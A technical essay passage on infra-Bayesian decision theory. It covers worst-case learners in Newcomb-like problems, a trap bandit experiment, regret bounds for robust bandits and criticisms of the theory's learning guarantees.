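Randomising helps in Death in Damascus only because Death can't foresee the draw. If Death knew which city the agent would actually go to, every policy in the original game would earn 0. This difference between predictors doesn't show up in Newcomb's problem.

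The coordination game shows the agent's advantage over value-based learners more clearly than the asymmetric game does. In Bell and colleagues' simulations of the asymmetric game, a learner that favored actions with higher estimated value, and reduced its randomness slowly enough, reliably converged to going to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In the coordination game, always choosing b is ratifiable although it earns only 1. A value-based learner can get stuck always choosing b, because choosing a against an opponent that always chooses b earns nothing. An agent that compares whole policies calculates that always choosing a earns 2.

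### The cost of caution

Worst-case choice does affect the agent's behaviour in the trap bandit, an experiment without a predictor. The agent chooses between two slot-machine arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, without knowing which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better arm is a trap that occasionally loses 1,000. The reported figures imply that each run lasts 100 pulls and that each pull of the trap has a 1 per cent chance of this loss.

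The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but none for whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that start with a probability that the world is risky. All the agents in the table choose whichever arm currently scores highest. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knows the true world.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
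|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.5% | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 99% | 4.5% | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 64.5% | 624.0 | 960.0 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 5.6 |

A pull of the trap yields 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 on average, which is 9.6 less than a pull of the other arm. A median regret of 9.6 therefore means that the agent pulled the trap once. The badly informed Bayesian pulled it 65 times in the median run. It believes the world is almost certainly safe, and every pull without a catastrophe strengthens that belief, so it tends to continue until a catastrophe occurs. With a 1 per cent risk per pull, half of such agents would have had a catastrophe by about the 69th pull.

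Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. This hardly helped the badly informed agent, whose median regret was still 580.8.

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the trap by choosing the arm that seems worse. Let r be its probability that a given arm is the better one. Pulling that arm has an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.4r if the world is safe and 0.3 − 9.6r if it is risky. The agent judges each arm by the lower value, which is always the risky one, so it prefers the arm with the smaller r. In a safe world, this leads it to pull the poorer arm, which adds 0.4 to its regret each time. The median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls.

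The agent can't discover its mistake by continuing to pull the poorer arm, because that arm behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of pulls, and would be about 400 after 1,000. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear. Kosoy and Appel's theory, however, usually measures regret against the most that any policy could guarantee. No policy that allows for a risky world can guarantee more than 0.3 a pull here, so by that standard the agent does nearly as well as it can.

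When most worlds are safe, the well-informed Bayesian does better, even counting its rare disasters. It loses about 600 in the one world in a hundred that is risky, which adds only about 6 to its average regret. The infra-Bayesian agent gives up nearly 40 in almost every run to avoid that loss.

A Bayesian agent could also be cautious without sets of distributions. If it gives a risky world probability w, a pull of an arm is worth 0.3 + (0.4 − 10w)r on average, so it avoids the arm that looks better whenever w is above 4 per cent. A Bayesian that started with a probability of 5 per cent would initially make the same choices as the infra-Bayesian agent and lose as much reward in safe worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent's designer doesn't have to choose that probability, but the agent would still avoid the better arm if the chance of a risky world were one in a million, unless the designer gave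 it a prior that reflects this.

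## Learning about a predictor from a broad prior

Every agent so far has started with a correct description of the predictor it faces, which Appel admitted in 2020 is "cheating, in a sense". Outside a thought experiment, an agent would have to learn whether anyone is predicting it.

Suppose an agent plays counterfactual mugging many times without knowing which of three kinds of stranger it faces. All three ask for $100 when the coin lands heads. A beggar does nothing on tails. A benefactor gives the agent $10,000 on tails, whatever the agent would have done on heads. A predictor gives the agent $10,000 on tails only if the agent would have paid on heads in that round. The agent should pay the predictor and refuse the other two.

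The agent can tell a beggar, a benefactor and a predictor apart by changing its policy. It starts by paying on heads and waits for the coin to land tails. If it then gets nothing, the stranger is a beggar, and the agent refuses from then on. If it gets $10,000, it starts refusing on heads and waits for tails again. A benefactor gives it the money again, but a predictor doesn't, in which case the agent goes back to paying permanently.

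This test costs $100 on average against a beggar or a benefactor. Against a predictor it costs $9,900, because the agent refuses for two rounds on average and gives up $4,950 in each. The cost doesn't grow with the length of the game, so over a million rounds it comes to about a cent a round.

An infra-Bayesian agent also has to allow for Murphy mispredicting it during the test. If Murphy hard-codes refusal while the agent is paying, the agent gets no money on tails and mistakes the predictor for a beggar. But half of the probability then disappears, as it does in a single game, and Murphy still does slightly better by predicting correctly.

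### Regret and learnability

Kosoy and Appel define learning by comparing the agent with one that already knows the right hypothesis. Write U_γ for the agent's total reward, discounted by a factor γ as in Gelb's theorem. The regret of a policy π on a hypothesis Θ is

R(π, Θ, γ) = max over π* of E_Θ(π*)[U_γ] − E_Θ(π)[U_γ],

where both expectations are worst cases. A collection of hypotheses Θ₁, Θ₂, … is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount factor, such that for every i

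R(π_γ, Θ_i, γ) tends to 0 as γ tends to 1.

The policy may depend on γ but not on i, because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is right. The three strangers form a learnable collection, and the test described above is a policy that learns it.

The agent's designer doesn't have to invent such a test. By Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 12, if a collection of hypotheses is learnable, then any family of policies that is optimal for a prior giving each hypothesis positive weight also learns the collection. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers the same result for credal sets.

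The proof uses the fact that a policy's value under the prior is the weighted average of its worst-case values on the hypotheses. The policy with the highest value therefore has the lowest average regret. Because the collection is learnable, some family of policies has average regret tending to zero, and the optimal policies do at least as well. Regret is never negative, so regret on a hypothesis with weight w is at most the average regret divided by w. For example, if the average is 0.0001 and the weight is 1 per cent, regret on that hypothesis is at most 0.01.

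Low regret means only that a learner does nearly as well as the guaranteed payoff, which is just $1,000 in the full-box problem with a perfect predictor. Kosoy has argued that we shouldn't expect a learner to do better there. In her view, an agent that observes something impossible under a hypothesis should discard that hypothesis and act on the others. The updateless answer requires the agent to keep following the hypothesis, which she called being "too updateless". Leong replied that he had higher expectations of learning agents, and Kosoy said there was probably an impossibility theorem. She then corrected herself, saying that an agent would take one box in a repeated version of the problem under infra-Bayesian physicalism, her later theory of agents that reason about the universe from the outside. If so, any impossibility theorem would apply only to some kinds of learner.

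### Traps and episodes

Some collections are not learnable because one mistake is permanent. Suppose that in one environment, taking X first gives maximal reward forever and taking Y first gives none, and that in a second environment the results are reversed. A policy that takes X first with probability x has regret 1 − x in the first environment and x in the second. At least one of these regrets is 1/2 or more, however patient the agent is. Learning theorists call such an irreversible choice a trap.

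The agent's test of the three strangers works because the agent loses only a few rounds if it makes a wrong move. The test would fail if some predictors left forever after the first refusal and others left forever after the first payment.

Dividing time into episodes removes traps, as long as nothing carries over from one episode to the next. In a bad episode, the agent then loses only that episode's share of the total, which tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. Kosoy pointed out that, for a finite set of episodic hypotheses, a learner can treat the best policy for each one as an arm of a slot machine and run Exp3, a standard algorithm that chooses arms at random and shifts towards those that have given high rewards. Its guarantee holds even if an adversary sets the rewards. The convergence theorem in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* also relies on separate episodes.

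Resets are not always necessary, since ordinary learning theory also has results for worlds with finitely many states where the agent can always get from any state to any other. But real agents face traps, most obviously death, and infra-Bayesianism has no special way to handle them. Kosoy regards traps and non-realizability as separate problems.

### How fast an agent can learn

Learnability by itself does not bound how fast an agent learns. Kosoy and her collaborators have derived rates for repeated choices in which each action has a credal set over possible outcomes. In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied slot machines whose arms each have a fixed but unknown credal set, and proved upper and lower bounds on regret for some natural classes of hypotheses.

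Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, made the setting much more general. Over T rounds, their regret is

T × (the best reward any action guarantees under the hypothesis) − (the total expected reward the agent gets),

in the worst environment consistent with the hypothesis. Several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, since each only constrains it. An agent with low regret on all of them earns, on average, about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, or more. This is how the theory does without realizability.

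Appel and Kosoy count a class as learnable only if regret grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1. Meeting this condition depends partly on how well the agent can estimate what will happen. Their estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds conflict with it. Another bettor profits if the odds overestimate the agent's rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can hold more than that total, so neither kind of error can continue for long. For N hypotheses, the accumulated error is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability 1 − δ, which is about 27 for two billion hypotheses and a δ of 1 per cent.

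An agent with good estimates can still choose badly if its actions don't reveal what it needs to know. Suppose some hypothesis predicts nearly the same results as the agent's current beliefs for every action it is taking. The agent won't soon be able to tell the two apart, so it needs actions that do reasonably well under both. Appel and Kosoy measure how much it may still lose with the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which depends on ε, the largest difference in predictions that would go unnoticed. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and estimation errors grow slowly enough, the class is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class at a power-law rate.

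Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of about √T for two kinds of problem. One is the robust linear bandit, where linear equations link actions to possible outcomes. The other is an episodic decision process with S visible states, A actions and H steps per episode, where the bound is roughly H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound for such processes grew as T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, ignoring the other factors, the earlier bound is 10,000 and the new one is 1,000. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

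*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a version of the linear problem in which actions and outcomes lie in Euclidean balls. The algorithm's regret also grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can improve on that rate. Kosoy and Pathak proved a T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

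The learner behind the T^(2/3) bound keeps a set of pairs of actions and average outcomes it currently considers possible. It picks the action with the best worst case within this set and repeats it for a fixed number of rounds. The set starts small, so the learner is optimistic. If the average outcome falls inside the set, the action is yielding about as much as the learner expected, and regret is low. If it falls outside, the learner enlarges the set. It does this only a few times, because the number of enlargements grows with the logarithm of T.

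The √T learner considers every outcome when it scores an action, but a penalty term gives less weight in the worst case to outcomes unlike those it has seen. It also checks the average outcome after every round, so it can drop an action as soon as the results clearly conflict with what it expected.

### Can these learners handle a predictor?

Kosoy and Pathak mention being predicted by another agent as one way that realizability can fail, and their model can express a simple predictor. In the Newcomb problem that Aryal and colleagues used, the agent takes one box with probability p, and a predictor with accuracy α reads p. Let y be 1 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty. Then

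average of y = (2α − 1)p + 1 − α,
expected reward = 10y + 1 − p.

Both lines are linear in p and y, which each lie between 0 and 1, an interval that is a one-dimensional ball. The learner can therefore treat p as its action and y as the outcome. It doesn't need to know α, or even that a predictor exists, because its hypotheses include every linear relation between p and the chance of a full box, including no relation at all. By the theorem, its regret compared with an agent that knows the true relation grows only as about √T. So if the predictor is accurate, the learner comes to take one box. Value-based learners don't learn this because they never compare one value of p with another.

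But Kosoy and Pathak show that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in every case. Probability distributions over three or more outcomes form a simplex. Newcomb's problem avoids this hardness because it has only two outcomes, full and empty. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where learning is hard even though finding the best action is easy once the hypothesis is known.

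Appel and Kosoy's framework can describe more complicated predictors, because an "action" may be a whole policy for an episode and the "observation" everything that happens in the episode. A hypothesis is then a map from policies to credal sets, much like a belief function, so it can describe a predictor that reads the policy. Their general theorem applies to such hypotheses, but the specific rate for decision processes does not, because it assumes that the agent sees the whole state, including any hard-coded policy.

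### The number of policies

Treating whole policies as actions gives the agent a very large number of actions to consider. Suppose the agent has two actions and two possible observations at each of H steps. A deterministic policy has to specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have seen so far, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(H−1) = 2^H − 1 of these sequences, so there are 2^(2^H − 1) policies.

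| Steps in an episode | Situations in which the agent must act | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 6 | 63 | about 9 × 10^18 |

Gelb's model has at least one state for every policy, because Murphy may hard-code any of them. With five steps, trying every policy at one per second would take an agent 68 years.

Exp3 would learn in such a problem because, as Kosoy and Pathak note, robust bandits with finitely many arms reduce to the problem it was designed for. With N policies as arms, its regret over T episodes is roughly √(NT), so T has to be well above N before the average regret is small.

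The guarantee also requires the predictor to respond to the policy that Exp3 has drawn for the episode. If the predictor instead responds to the probabilities with which Exp3 draws each policy, two-boxing earns more than one-boxing whatever those probabilities are, so the same guarantee makes Exp3 two-box almost all the time.

Kosoy dismissed Exp3 as "blind trial and error" that misses the point of having hypotheses. An agent that exploits the problem's structure, as she wants, can need far fewer episodes. Suppose that at the end of each five-step episode, Omega pays $100 if the agent would take its second action in one particular situation out of the 31, and that taking this action costs $1 each time. An agent that knows all this except which situation matters can plan to take the second action in about half of the situations and see whether Omega pays. Each episode halves the number of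 candidates, so the agent needs only five episodes to find the right one.

The structure of the hypotheses helps here more than their number does. If Omega paid only agents whose policy exactly matched a secret policy, each failure would eliminate only one candidate, and the agent could do no better than to try them one by one.

No published bound shows that an agent can exploit this kind of structure in Gelb's models generally. When Kosoy discussed the question with Leong, before her work on bandits appeared, she said that counterfactual mugging requires models with hidden states. Nobody had then proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for such models, but she thought it very likely that one exists. Planning is hard even in ordinary models with hidden states, and she considers that difficulty separate from the puzzles about prediction.

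### Why assume the worst?

The results so far all score policies by their worst case. Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory for a newsletter on AI alignment, doubted that this was essential. He suggested giving a misprediction a reward of minus infinity and scoring each policy by its best case. In Newcomb's problem that gives

one-boxing: max($1,000,000, −∞) = $1,000,000,
two-boxing: max(−∞, $1,000) = $1,000,

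so the agent still takes one box. Kosoy agreed that the behaviour is the same. The penalty does have to go with best-case scoring, though, because an agent that assumed the worst would expect minus infinity from every policy and have no reason to prefer any of them.

Kosoy defends worst-case scoring because it provides guarantees. If a class of hypotheses is learnable and the true environment satisfies one of them, a patient agent gets at least about as much as that hypothesis guarantees. Best-case scoring offers no comparable guarantee. In the betting game with unknown odd bits, an optimist would value every bet at $1.10 and might lose $1 every time. Kosoy also mentioned an unpublished theorem that virtually any guarantee one might want from a policy can be written as a worst-case problem of this kind.

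This is a good reason to prefer the worst case for learning, but it doesn't show that prediction problems require it. Shah was right on that narrower point.

Shah also wondered whether worst-case reasoning reflects what an agent knows. Suppose the agent suspects that whoever picks the odd bits slightly favours 1. A cautious person might make a small bet, but an agent whose set allows any odd bits never bets on them. Appel answered that the agent should also have other hypotheses, including some under which the odd bits are predictable. It would then probably bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing. This policy profits if the bits are predictable and loses little otherwise.

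The same answer applies to the criticism that the theory is far too pessimistic. One reader objected that in the worst case he would have a stroke within seconds, and that he didn't choose policies on that basis. Kosoy replied that a hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that hypothesis. Under the theory, the agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

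Appel answered a reader's question about an agent that plays slot machines while a meteor might strike at any time. Suppose the agent has two arms and gives a weight of 0.95 to the hypothesis that they pay 0.7 and 0.3 on average, and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything may happen, including a meteor strike that makes both arms worthless. The arms are then worth 0.665 and 0.285, and the agent pulls the better one as if there were no meteor, because a hypothesis under which every action has the same worst case never affects the choice.

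A further objection was that some actions, such as saying goodbye to one's family, would keep their value even if the meteor came. Suppose a phone call home is worth 0.1 under the meteor hypothesis and loses 0.001 otherwise. The agent then gains 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 by calling and loses about 0.001, so it calls, which seems sensible. If it had put all its hypotheses into a single set with no weights, it would have planned only for the meteor. So the reply to the objection that the agent is too pessimistic depends on a reasonable prior, which the designer has to supply.

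### Weighting distributions by their record

An agent could also use regret to choose its actions. An action's regret under a distribution is how far its expected reward falls short of the best action's, and the agent would pick the action whose largest regret across its set of distributions is smallest. Kosoy and Appel instead use regret to judge how well an agent has learned.

Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give each distribution a weight and apply a weighted version of this rule. They introduced the weights because agents that update each distribution separately cannot always learn. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent sees five heads in a row. Each distribution still gives the next toss the same chance of heads, so an agent that only updates them separately has learned nothing about that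 toss. If the agent also multiplies each weight by the probability its distribution gave to the five heads, weights that started equal end up at a ratio of 59,049 to 1 in favor of 0.9.

In infra-Bayesianism, the scale factor λ of an a-measure does the same job, and a-measures can reproduce the weighted rule exactly. Take a distribution with weight w between 0 and 1, and rewards on the same scale. Write V for the expected reward of a policy under that distribution, and V* for the highest expected reward any policy has under it. Set λ = w and b = 1 − wV*. The a-measure's value is then

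wV + 1 − wV* = 1 − w(V* − V),

which is 1 minus the weighted regret. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the one with the smallest maximum weighted regret. Kosoy has made the general point that choosing by regret reduces to worst-case choice if hypotheses may depend on the utility function, as b does here.

Weights alone don't teach an agent to one-box against a predictor. If every distribution in the agent's set gives the opaque box a fixed probability of being full, whatever the agent does, then one-boxing earns $1,000 less than two-boxing under all of them. An agent that follows Halpern and Leung's rule will therefore take both boxes, regardless of the weights.

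### What low regret doesn't rule out

David Matolcsi, a mathematician who studied the theory for three months under Kosoy's mentorship, wrote the most detailed criticism of its claims about learning. He thought the theory was well suited to Newcomb-like problems and that its failure with transparent boxes was relatively minor. His doubts were about how it handles non-realizability, the problem it was meant to solve.

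He began with an example of how ordinary guarantees fail. An agent loses 1 whenever it takes action Y and nothing when it takes X, whatever it observes. All its hypotheses are bandits, in which the chance of observing 0 or 1 depends only on the latest action. Its policy is to take Y while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch permanently to X when the pattern breaks. Under any bandit the pattern soon breaks, so the policy's regret tends to zero as γ tends to 1. But if the observations alternate forever, the agent loses 1 in every round. Adding alternating worlds to the hypotheses doesn't help, because a policy could fail in the same way on another pattern that all the hypotheses make improbable.

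An infra-Bayesian learner can avoid this by including in its prior the hypothesis that anything may happen. Under that hypothesis, always taking X guarantees zero loss, so a policy with low regret must take X nearly all the time, whatever pattern appears.

Matolcsi agreed that the theory improves on ordinary learning theory but was unsure by how much. He complained that it had many definitions and few results, and suspected that a useful hypothesis would have to be almost as detailed as a full description of the world. The later regret bounds for bandits partly address the lack of results. His worry about detail is still fair, especially for predictors, since a hypothesis about a predictor may have to cover billions of policies unless it has a simple structure.

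He also showed that the guarantees allow strange behaviour. For example, an agent may have learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. If something unexpectedly good then happens elsewhere, the agent is doing better than its guarantee, so it can touch the stove and still have low regret.

Kosoy confirmed this with a small example. Observing p gives a loss of 0 and observing q gives a loss of 1, while action a adds nothing and action b adds 0.1. If anything may happen, the agent might see q every time, so the lowest average loss it can guarantee is 1, by always taking a. A policy that takes b after every p has the same guarantee, because each p avoids a loss of 1 and the b that follows adds only 0.1. This policy has no regret, although the added 0.1 may be unnecessary each time.

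She replied that a sensible algorithm wouldn't behave like this. It would follow the best policy for some hypothesis that fits its experience, so it would touch the stove only if such a policy called for it. She looked for a stricter standard that would rule out the waste, but the difficulty was that taking b might be what makes p appear. Letting the agent randomise in a way that Murphy can't observe might have helped, but the theory would then be unable to represent at least some predictors.

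She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never rule out that doing so brings some benefit, "either causally or acausally". Paying $100 on heads in counterfactual mugging looks just as pointless to an agent that hasn't yet tried paying and then waited for the coin to land tails.
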